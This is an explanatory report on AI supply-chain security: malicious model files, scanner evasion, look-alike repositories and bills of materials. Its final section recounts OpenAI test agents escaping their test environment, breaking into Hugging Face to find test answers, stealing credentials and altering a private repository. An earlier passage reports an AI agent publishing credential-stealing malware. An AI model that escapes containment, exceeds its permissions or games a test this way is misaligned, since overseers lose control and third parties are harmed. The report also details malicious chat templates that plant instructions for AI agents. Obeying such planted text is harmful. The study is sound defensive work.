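# Security of AI Software Supply Chains and the AI Bill of Materials

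## What an AI system is built from, and what a bill of materials records

The AI supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes to an AI system: the people who collect the training data, the laboratory that trains the model, the volunteers who maintain the software libraries, the firms that host the files, and the tools that package the result. Most of these contributors never deal with the company that sells the finished system, and the company often could not name them, which attackers have exploited.

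One proposed remedy is a bill of materials. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and other AI parts. How useful such a list would be depends on what the parts are and how they go wrong.

### One support chatbot and its parts

Suppose a retailer of kitchen appliances wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and repairs. Its engineers do not train a model from nothing. They download an open model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) anyone may copy. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own, and connect it to the shop's manuals and order system. They end up with this:

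| Part | What it does in the chatbot | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Produces the language; a set of weight files from a model hub, a public store of models and datasets | An AI laboratory, though a stranger may have converted and re-uploaded the files |
| Fine-tuning data | Teaches the model the shop's tone and products | The shop (old support chats) and the compilers of a public dialogue dataset |
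| Document store | Holds manuals and return rules, which the chatbot searches before it answers | The shop, the appliance makers, and the makers of the search database and of a second, smaller model that does the matching |
| Libraries | Read PDFs, handle web requests, load the model | Hundreds of volunteers and companies |
| Serving software | Loads the weights onto the graphics processors and answers requests | An open-source project |
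| Model gateway | Sends each request to the shop's own model or to a commercial one, and holds the access keys | An open-source project or a vendor |
| Agent add-ons | Let the chatbot look up an order or start a refund: agent skills (bundles of instructions, sometimes with code) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol) | Anyone who publishes one |
| Build tools | Test, package and publish each new version | Several vendors and open-source projects |

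This inventory is ordinary. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security in language-model systems, lists nearly the same parts. Its worked example is also a retailer, but one that embeds a vendor's finished chatbot in its website. That retailer presumably depends on most of the parts in the table too, but sees almost none of them. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint government guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published, adds hardware and third-party services.

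AI applications can depend on long chains of models and libraries. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) examined 3,859 applications that developers had published on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. They recorded which models each application linked to, followed the fine-tuning links between models in both directions, and traced each library's dependencies until none remained. Of the 2,975 models that applications used directly, 42.8% were derived from another model. The longest chain of fine-tuning had 40 steps. Library chains were most often seven levels deep and at most fifteen. Nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, so many are probably hobby projects. A company's chatbot might be built with more care, but it would also have more parts.

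### Why attackers go after suppliers

An attacker who alters a library that the retailer uses can compromise everyone who installs the altered copy, rather than just the retailer. The victims install the code themselves from a source they already trust, and it runs with whatever access the unaltered version had. For the model gateway, that access includes the keys to every model the company pays for.

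Reuse decides how far an altered part can travel. Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 models, 90.1% of all those they collected, back to just 161. Some of that concentration comes from the method, since their crawler started at models in use and gathered up the descendants. Even so, 26 root models had more than 1,000 derivatives each. (Tampering with a base model does nothing to copies that people downloaded earlier, so the reach of a new attack is smaller than the family tree.)

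An accidental flaw in Log4j, a small logging library for Java programs, gives a better idea of the scale. Attackers began exploiting the flaw, which was serious, in late 2021. It affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of the main public repository for that language, according to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*. A flaw planted deliberately could spread as widely.

### Malicious, flawed or simply unknown

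People use "supply chain risk" for three problems that need different defences.

Some parts are malicious, meaning that someone made or altered them to do harm. For example, an agent skill that tracks parcels might also copy customers' addresses to a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), lists poisoned data and backdoors alongside malicious code. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

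Other parts contain unintentional flaws, which is the more common case. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examines 529 reported vulnerabilities in 77 projects. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) covers 13,486 packages but finds only 180 vulnerabilities that affect them directly. The count is probably lower because researchers study a few well-known projects closely and barely examine the rest, so a package with no reported vulnerabilities may simply not have been checked. Among the applications that Ma and colleagues examined, 49% relied on libraries with known flaws, and about 70% of those could have reduced the risk by updating.

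The third problem is parts of unknown origin. The retailer's public dialogue dataset may be good, but if nobody recorded who compiled it or from what, nobody can rule out the other two problems. Datasets are the parts whose origin is most often unknown. Only 308 of the 3,859 applications mentioned their datasets directly. Ma and colleagues widened the search to model descriptions and found 2,406 datasets, but they could connect only 68 of them to a related dataset.

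The phrase "AI-driven supply chain" is also ambiguous. It can mean the parts of AI systems, as in the table, or ordinary software whose parts an AI tool picked. For example, a developer asks a coding assistant for a returns page, the assistant suggests a library, and the developer adds it. The returns page contains no AI, but an AI system picked one of its parts. The chatbot can have both kinds of supply-chain problem if its engineers use coding assistants, and most probably do.

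### How parts arrive, and how to check them

A dependency is software, a model or a dataset that a system needs and that someone else made. For example, the chatbot's document store depends on a library that reads PDF manuals. That library may need pillow, a popular library for handling images, which makes pillow a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of a dependency. The retailer's staff did not choose pillow and may not know about it. Ma and colleagues counted 36 critical known vulnerabilities in pillow, more than in any other library in their collection.

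Developers get libraries from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When the retailer's engineer requests the PDF library by name, an installer fetches it from PyPI along with the other libraries it depends on. Much of this happens in a build pipeline, which automatically tests, packages and publishes software. When an engineer changes one line of the chatbot's code, the pipeline downloads the libraries, runs the tests and puts the new version online, usually without anyone looking at the downloads.

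By default, the installer often takes the newest release that fits. Pinning prevents this by fixing a dependency to one exact version. If the engineers pin version 4.2.1 of the PDF library, the installer skips a malicious 4.2.2 that an attacker publishes overnight. The drawback is that it also skips a legitimate 4.2.2 that repairs a flaw.

A hash makes the pin stricter. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the engineers recorded the hash of the base model's weights in March and a fresh download in June has a different hash, the file has changed. The hash does not show whether the March file was safe.

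A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The laboratory signs its weights, the retailer checks the signature, and a copy altered in transit fails the check. But an attacker who steals the key, or who gets into the laboratory's pipeline before the signing step, can get a valid signature on a bad file. In *TAIBOM*, a design for an AIBOM with signatures throughout, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

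A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2024-3660 identifies a flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks, that let attackers inject code. Engineers who use Keras can look up that number to learn which versions to avoid. Models and datasets have no comparable catalogue, so Ma and colleagues had to search user discussions for problems. After checking the results by hand, they kept only 8.9% of them.

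### From factory parts lists to software

Manufacturers kept bills of materials long before programmers did. If a part proves defective, a manufacturer can use the list to find which products contain it. Carmody, Coravos and colleagues (2021), in *Building resilient medical technology supply chains with a software bill of materials*, explain this history through the work of W. Edwards Deming, whose ideas about quality shaped Japanese manufacturing, including Toyota's. They compare a software bill of materials to the ingredients list on a food packet. Energy companies were putting component lists into their standard contract language by 2014, and financial firms took up the idea soon after. Financial firms also treated a vendor's inability to supply a list as a sign of immaturity and a possible reason to ask for a discount.

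In 2018, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, invited industry to help address its worry that vendors ship products with out-of-date components and may never update them. The first public meeting took place that July. Working groups then debated what a list of components should look like and which formats could carry it, and medical device makers tested the idea with hospitals.

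In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to define the minimum elements, the fields a software bill of materials (SBOM) is expected to contain. The department's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), published on 12 July, lists seven: supplier name, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, SBOM author, and timestamp. It recommends including a hash but does not require one. Suppliers must list the top-level dependencies and, where they cannot list deeper ones, mark the gap as a "known unknown".

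The Log4j vulnerability came five months later, and accounts conflict on how well the lists worked. NTIA (2022) wrote that enterprises with SBOMs had quickly worked out whether they had the library and where, but it named none of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that the Department of Homeland Security asked to investigate, spoke to nearly 80 organisations and individuals and reported that many companies could not quickly find their vulnerable code. It also said, in a passage quoted by the software company Tidelift, that it had talked to groups representing organisations that use SBOMs, and none reported having found vulnerable copies that way. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, put this a little more broadly, writing that none of the organisations had used software inventories to find Log4j. Either version is better evidence than NTIA's unnamed enterprises.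 The board blamed missing version numbers, fields that suppliers filled in differently, and a resulting lack of automation, all of which better lists could fix.

AI entered the discussion on 18 August 2023, in a post from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argued that AI is software, so SBOMs should cover AI models and all their dependencies, including data. They also wanted the field to adopt vulnerability identifiers such as CVEs.

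### What an ordinary SBOM misses in the chatbot

An ordinary SBOM of the chatbot would list the libraries, the serving software and the gateway, with versions, and might well list nothing else. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced the 2021 list in July 2026, includes a component's hash and the SBOM author's signature among the minimum elements. But it allows an SBOM to exclude non-code files and defines the hash for executable components, so an SBOM could omit the base model's weights, the old support chats and the repair manuals. CISA accepts that AI systems may need further elements and leaves those to the separate guidance it published with its G7 partners in May 2026.

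*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) names datasets, trained models, fine-tuned checkpoints (saved states of a model) and data pipelines as things that SBOM standards for traditional software could not meaningfully describe. Adding rows alone would not close the gap, because the 2021 minimum elements have only one relationship, "X is included in Y". That suits pillow, which sits inside the program, where a scanner can often find it. It fits the support chats poorly, because they were used to change the model's weights but are stored elsewhere, and no scanner can recover a list of datasets from the finished model. Safronov and colleagues call such parts loosely coupled, and add that the data, the model and the running system often belong to different organisations.

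Even an AIBOM with all the right fields would have gaps. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo in favour of AIBOMs, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) concede that the largest commercial suppliers often treat training data as a trade secret. They would keep the training data field anyway and have the supplier record that the information is missing. They also concede that a list of parts cannot capture what a system does at a given moment. If the chatbot calls an MCP server that somebody else runs, the list can name the server, but the operator can change the server's answers without changing the list.

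### The test for each case

For each threat case in the coming sections, we assess whether a bill of materials would have prevented the harm, revealed it, or only sped up the response.

Prevention means that a bad component never runs. Suppose the retailer's pipeline rejects any model whose maker is not named in the bill of materials. It would then block a base model from an anonymous account. The bill of materials provides the information this rule depends on, but it could not block the model without the rule.

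To reveal a harm, a bill of materials must let someone find a harmful component that is already in the system before anyone else reports it. For example, if the hash a laboratory lists for its model weights differs from the hash of the file on a retailer's server, an engineer who compares the two knows that something is wrong.

Speed is the most modest of the three. Once someone else has found and announced a problem, the retailer wants to know whether it has the affected component and where. The Department of Commerce mainly had this use in mind in 2021, and CISA still promises a significantly better response time, though it gives no figure. After Log4j, that promise also needs to be checked case by case.

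A bill of materials records what went into a build, so it lists a malicious library by name and version, like any other component. The list can also be entirely correct while the software is compromised. The Department of Commerce pointed out in 2021 that several recent attacks had targeted the tools that build software rather than the listed components. For each case, we therefore assume a complete and current list, which most companies lack, and ask what someone could have done with it.

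## Malicious code inside model files

Many models come in file formats that can run a stranger's code when an engineer opens the file, and that code gets whatever access the engineer has. The retailer's engineers took their base model from a model hub and probably thought of it as just data, a few gigabytes of numbers that do nothing until the serving software uses them.

### How opening a file can run a program

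A trained model in a computer's memory is a set of connected objects, including tables of weights, layers that use those tables, and settings. To share the model, a developer saves these objects to a file, and the recipient's software rebuilds them. Python comes with a tool for this called pickle, which can save almost any object. PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, uses pickle, and so do many others.

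A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) count 68 kinds of instruction. Most do something simple, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but six can bring in outside Python code and run it.

Some model files name functions for Python to call when someone loads the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an ordinary example, in which a table of weights is saved with the name of the function that will read the weights back in. But Python will call any function that the file names, including one that runs operating-system commands. An attacker who publishes such a file can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who loads it, even before that person uses the model. Security researchers have publicised the danger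 since 2011.

### What safetensors stops, and what it leaves open

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022, and independent auditors have examined it. A safetensors file stores the weights and a little metadata, such as the name and size of each table, and the format has no instruction that could call a function. The loader also rejects any file that contains material beyond its declared tables, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026).

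The format is safe because of what it leaves out, including the model's architecture, the code that determines how the weights combine. The user's software already has that code for common designs, but an unusual design comes with its own Python files, which run only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The format of the weights gives no protection against malicious code in those files. Flaws can also bypass the option. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three CVEs in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

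*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted 15 model file formats by whether they can carry code. Five, pickle and its close relatives, can carry any Python code, and four from TensorFlow and Keras can carry some. The other six looked safe, among them safetensors, NumPy's array files and GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers. Attackers have since used both NumPy and GGUF files. A NumPy file can contain a pickle, which runs if the user allows it, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face. The GGUF attacks came in November 2026.

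Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model, and 21% offered nothing else, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. In a later count of files, Ohayon and colleagues found that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files over two quarters. Some of those pickles hold training settings and no weights, so the count probably overstates pickle's share of models. Pickle survives partly because it conveniently stores both the weights and the architecture in one file. Developers who convert a model to safetensors also often leave the old pickle in place for older software.

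### The cases so far

Zhao and colleagues did the first systematic search for malicious models. They built a tool called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from model files and from the scripts that load some datasets, then traces how information flows through the code without running it. For example, code is suspicious if it reads saved passwords and sends them over a network connection. Finally, MalHug checks for known malicious patterns, such as certain shell commands.

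MalHug found 91 malicious models (76 pickles and 15 Keras models) among 705,991, and nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets. One of the scripts stole passwords from Chrome. Some of the others were researchers' demonstrations. Nobody had a reliable set of known malicious models at the time, so the study could not estimate how many MalHug missed.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that each opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer through which an attacker can type commands. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged neither model, because Python's loader could run instructions from a file that the scanner failed to read. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI. It had reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner.

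Whoever made these two files was probably testing a method. The files did not imitate any popular model, and PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs also thought it was a test, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*.

The file that Ali and Case found on 30 March 2026 was more dangerous, because ordinary software could load it. It posed as a model from Qwen2, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and it too opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the advisory on the case, reports that the file had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner result on its page read either "No issue" or "Queued". The disguise was poor, since the model described in the settings file would need about 300 megabytes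 of weights and this file had 10.2 kilobytes. Ali and Case believe it was the first real attack to use a method of evading scanners that academic researchers had already published.

Later attacks reached many more people, mostly by putting the harmful code alongside the model weights. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI privacy tool with a look-alike name passed 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

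From September, somebody published 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face through seven accounts, most of them posing as small Qwen2 test models. Pluto Security uncovered the campaign, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories had over 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for one that contained no model. If the user had enabled trust_remote_code, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the user's graphics processors. Hugging Face's scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed the attack. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

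Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because they include automated downloads and downloads by people who never opened the file. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

On 24 November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose custom code stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the findings of the security company JFrog. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

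Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. Loading a GGUF file does not run code from it, so the attacks relied on a user or an AI agent to run the malicious code. They used the chat template, a small program in the file that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Two of the models carried a Windows trojan, and the template made the model ask the user to run a command that would start the trojan. In the other three, the template could insert a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so the template part of the attack would work on them too.

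Real malware is still rare. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face by users between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,600, and described only two as real-world malware. The rest were presumably tests and demonstrations. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real malware.

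### How scanners decide

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan, made by Protect AI, scan a model file without running it. Each tool flags the file if it would import any function on the tool's list of forbidden functions.

Attackers keep getting past these lists. Python's standard library and the common machine-learning libraries contain a huge number of functions, many of which can start a program or open a network connection indirectly, and an attacker needs only one that the list's maintainers missed. The scanner must also be able to unpack every kind of file that the loading software accepts, and both nullifAI and the March file exploited gaps in unpacking. Attackers can also download the scanners for free and test a file on them before publishing it. Ali and Case used 29 published evasion variants to test four scanners that read files without running them, and none caught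 all 29. On the ten variants that concerned packaging, the best scanner caught five.

A longer list would cause more false alarms, because a function's name often does not show what it will do. For example, getattr fetches a named part of an object. An attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but ordinary models use it routinely. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses in model files and found no malicious ones.

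The opposite approach is to allow only functions known to be harmless. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since late 2024, works this way and would presumably have blocked the March file. But it also blocks good models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the loader could not open. Some library maintainers respond by turning the restriction off for their users.

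Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, replaces the single list with a separate policy for each library. It analyses the library's source code to identify the functions a benign model from that library needs, and blocks all others during loading. In their tests on 84 malicious and 252 benign models, PickleBall blocked every malicious model but loaded only 79.8% of the benign ones. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer benign models than PickleBall. An attacker could in theory still assemble something harmful from the allowed functions, but this is much harder.

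SafePickle detects malicious pickle files without using a list of functions. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and translated each into ordinary Python code to label it by hand. They then trained classifiers only on the percentage of each kind of instruction in a file. The best was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. On test files from the same collection, it caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 3% of the benign ones. It also caught all nine evasive files that the team recreated from published research.

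The headline result is an F1 score of 90.01%, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malicious files caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The two scores do not seem to measure the same thing, though. Judging by the error rates in the paper, the random forest's 90.01% is the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign files, while PickleScan's score covers only malicious files. On malicious files alone, the random forest would score about 82%, still the best in that test.

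The classifier's results on unfamiliar files are a bigger problem. When Ohayon and colleagues tested it on PickleBall's dataset, it flagged 39.2% of the benign files and caught 93.0% of the malicious ones. PickleScan flagged only 7.5% of the benign files and caught 97.2% of the malicious ones.

Ali and Case take yet another approach. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model on an isolated machine and watches for harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data out. They compared it with other tools on PickleBall's dataset:

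| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and signs of known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Allowed functions | 84 | 51 |
| DynaHug | Classifier trained on the behaviour of benign models | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Harmful behaviour while the model runs | 47 | 0 |

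ModelShield's result of 47 looks worse than it is, because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Some of the other missed files needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and real malware could have the same requirements.

These numbers depend heavily on the test set-up. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every benign file in PickleBall's dataset, whereas Ali and Case report that it flagged 16 of 252. The two teams used different versions of ModelScan, and Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue it listed as an alarm. These differences may explain the gap.

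Results on a fixed dataset also say little about new uploads. PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious files in the table, but only 56% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in 2026. ModelScan fell from 89% to 29%. (ModelShield's own score on those 41 is 100% by construction, because it was the tool that found them.)

In a test that Ali and Case ran on 10,000 models from their scan, the four scanners that only read files flagged 565 models between them. Ali and Case checked by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, five of which ModelShield had caught. With about 70 harmless models flagged for each malicious one, an engineer would probably stop investigating the alarms long before the end.

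### What a bill of materials would have changed

Suppose the retailer had used the March file and kept a perfect AIBOM. The AIBOM would have listed the repository, the account that published it and the correct hash. These details would not have revealed the attack, because nobody had recorded that hash as malicious until 30 March.

Ohayon and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that collects results from dozens of antivirus engines, for the hash of each file in their collection. VirusTotal had a record of malicious activity for only 7.69% of the malicious files. In a separate set of five pickle files with working malware, it recognised none.

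Once someone has identified a malicious file, its hash is very useful for finding other copies. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked on 29 November whether Düzgün's five models had spread. Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Ollama, another popular source of models, still offered one, with 173 downloads shown on its page. Cornelißen confirmed that it was the same file without downloading it, because the hash Ollama listed matched the one Düzgün had published. A company with hashes in its AIBOM could search its own systems the same way within minutes. By the test's definition, this is a faster response, since Düzgün had already found the file.

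A rule to accept only safetensors files and never allow custom code would have protected the retailer from nullifAI, the March file and the cryptocurrency miners. An AIBOM could support this rule by recording each model's format and whether it comes with code, although an engineer can see both on the model's page. Under the rule, the retailer could not use about a fifth of the popular models until somebody converted them.

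Pinning would have helped with the two GGUF models that carried the trojan. Their publisher uploaded them with the trojan already inside and changed the chat templates later, on 26 November. A company that had pinned the earlier version by its hash would still have had the trojan on its disks, but not the template that prompted users to run it.

A malicious pickle does its damage when someone first opens it, so deleting the file afterward doesn't undo the harm. The retailer's engineers may well have tried a dozen base models on their own laptops before choosing one. Even a perfect AIBOM for the finished chatbot would list only the model they kept.

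## Knowing whose model it is: look-alike names and the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Someone has to download a malicious model file before it can do harm, and engineers usually pick models by name. A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account that published it and the model itself, as in openai/privacy-filter for OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting look-alike names, notes that names on PyPI have only one part. The two-part name shows which account a model comes from, but it doesn't show who runs that account or which file the engineer will download.

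### What a name refers to

Behind each name is a repository, a set of files whose past versions the hub keeps. Every saved version has its own identifier, a long string computed from the contents. Software can ask for one exact version by adding this identifier, called a revision, to the name. Without a revision it fetches whatever is newest, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain in their research for the security company Palo Alto Networks. (A revision can also be a label such as "main", but the owner can move a label to a new version, so only the long identifier pins anything.)

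The same model name can therefore point to different files on different days. Usually the owner has uploaded an improvement, but someone may instead have stolen the owner's access token, taken over the account name, or broken into the hub and changed the files.

Pinning a revision is an old option that many engineers skip. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that Hugging Face's protections, including downloads by revision and checks on organisations' identity, had gaps or few users.

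### Look-alikes

The fake OpenAI privacy tool of May 2026 was named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The second half matched the real name exactly, and "Open-OSS" is a plausible account name for an open-source release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the page also copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that within 18 hours it was the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with 667 likes, largely from automated accounts. The download count was almost certainly inflated too. An engineer who sensibly checked the model's popularity would have found reassuring numbers that the attacker had probably faked.

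In June 2025, researchers at Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large count of look-alikes on Hugging Face. They compared models against the 100 most downloaded models, and datasets against the 100 top trending datasets. They also searched for look-alike organisation accounts.

| | Number examined | Look-alikes | What closer study found |
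|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, going by a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The researchers call all 1,574 models "potentially malicious", but only about 164 had anything suspicious about them beyond the resemblance. The other 1,400 or so may be innocent. The percentages for models and datasets also measure different things, since someone can impersonate a well-known dataset without putting anything harmful in the copy.

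A small change to a popular name is a warning sign in a package registry, but it is weak evidence of impersonation on a model hub. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, found that such changes are normal. Someone who converts a model to GGUF, for example, typically keeps the name and adds "GGUF" at the end. According to the study, detectors built for package registries would miss attackers who exploit this habit. The count of 1,574 could also be too low, because a comparison with the 100 most downloaded models misses imitations of newer or less popular ones.

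Attackers can also copy the first half of the name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organisation accounts on Hugging Face whose names imitate, or exactly match, those of known companies. If a company has never opened an account there, someone else may already have registered its name.

### When an account name changes hands

A look-alike name works only if the engineer makes a mistake, but Saraf and Balassiano found a way to supply the wrong model under the correct name. When a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name. Software that still pointed to that name would then fetch the new owner's files.

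Suppose a larger company buys the laboratory that made the retailer's base model, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the chatbot keeps working and nobody at the retailer updates the name. If a stranger later claims the old account name and publishes a model with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the retailer's next build downloads the stranger's model. Deleting the account without transferring the models is a little safer, because the download fails and somebody will probably investigate.

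Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names of this kind in Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's data-science site Kaggle and thousands of open-source projects. In Vertex AI, some of these models still had a green tick, meaning Google had confirmed they would run on its service. To test the risk, the researchers claimed one abandoned name from each of the Google and Microsoft catalogues and published a harmless-looking model containing test code. Both services ran the code, which gave the researchers access to the machine hosting the model, although Google's was a container with limited reach. The researchers then removed the code. They describe no real attack of this kind.

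Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue daily, blocking models whose owner has disappeared. This should stop most cases, but an attacker who claims a name between two scans might make the model look as if it has an owner again. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. They report no specific change at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

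### The breach of July 2026

An engineer who has the right model name and revision still relies on the hub to send the right files. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted there. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers.

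The two companies made the connection through stolen credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while cleaning up its own breach.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first found 14 users' credentials, all with write permission, in a public dataset on 10 July. The next day, a Saturday, they uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing servers, first to read secrets and then to run commands. By Monday they had run code on 41 of these servers, taken full control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They also had credentials for the company's private network, several cloud environments, its code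 repositories and its staff messaging, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

For users of the hub, the pressing question was whether the agents had altered anything that people download. In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it described as "verified clean". It did not explain how it had checked either group.

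A technical timeline published in late July gave more detail. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its description of the datasets after publication. Investigators recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, matched them with Hugging Face's records, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

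That is good evidence about what the agents did, but it covers only the actions the investigators could recover. A more direct test would compare the hosted files with hashes recorded before 9 July, and the summary mentions no such comparison.

Some details in OpenAI's report also complicate the reassurance. The agents changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and proposed the change as a draft, which set off an automated build workflow. Nobody merged or released the change. The agents also put stolen private data into public datasets and used a public dataset to pass instructions to the servers they controlled. "No tampering" presumably refers only to content that other people had published.

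HiddenLayer found that live credentials sat in public repositories during the campaign, where anyone watching could have copied them and joined in. One was a database credential with no expiry date. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

The public models were probably untouched, perhaps mainly because the agents wanted test answers and had no interest in the models. An intruder with other aims could have spent the same weekend trying to plant a backdoor in a popular model. It is unclear whether the agents' access to the servers would have let them rewrite any hosted model, but the 14 user credentials would at least have let them change those users' own repositories, since the hub treats an upload made with a stolen token as the owner's.

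### Checks that do not depend on the hub

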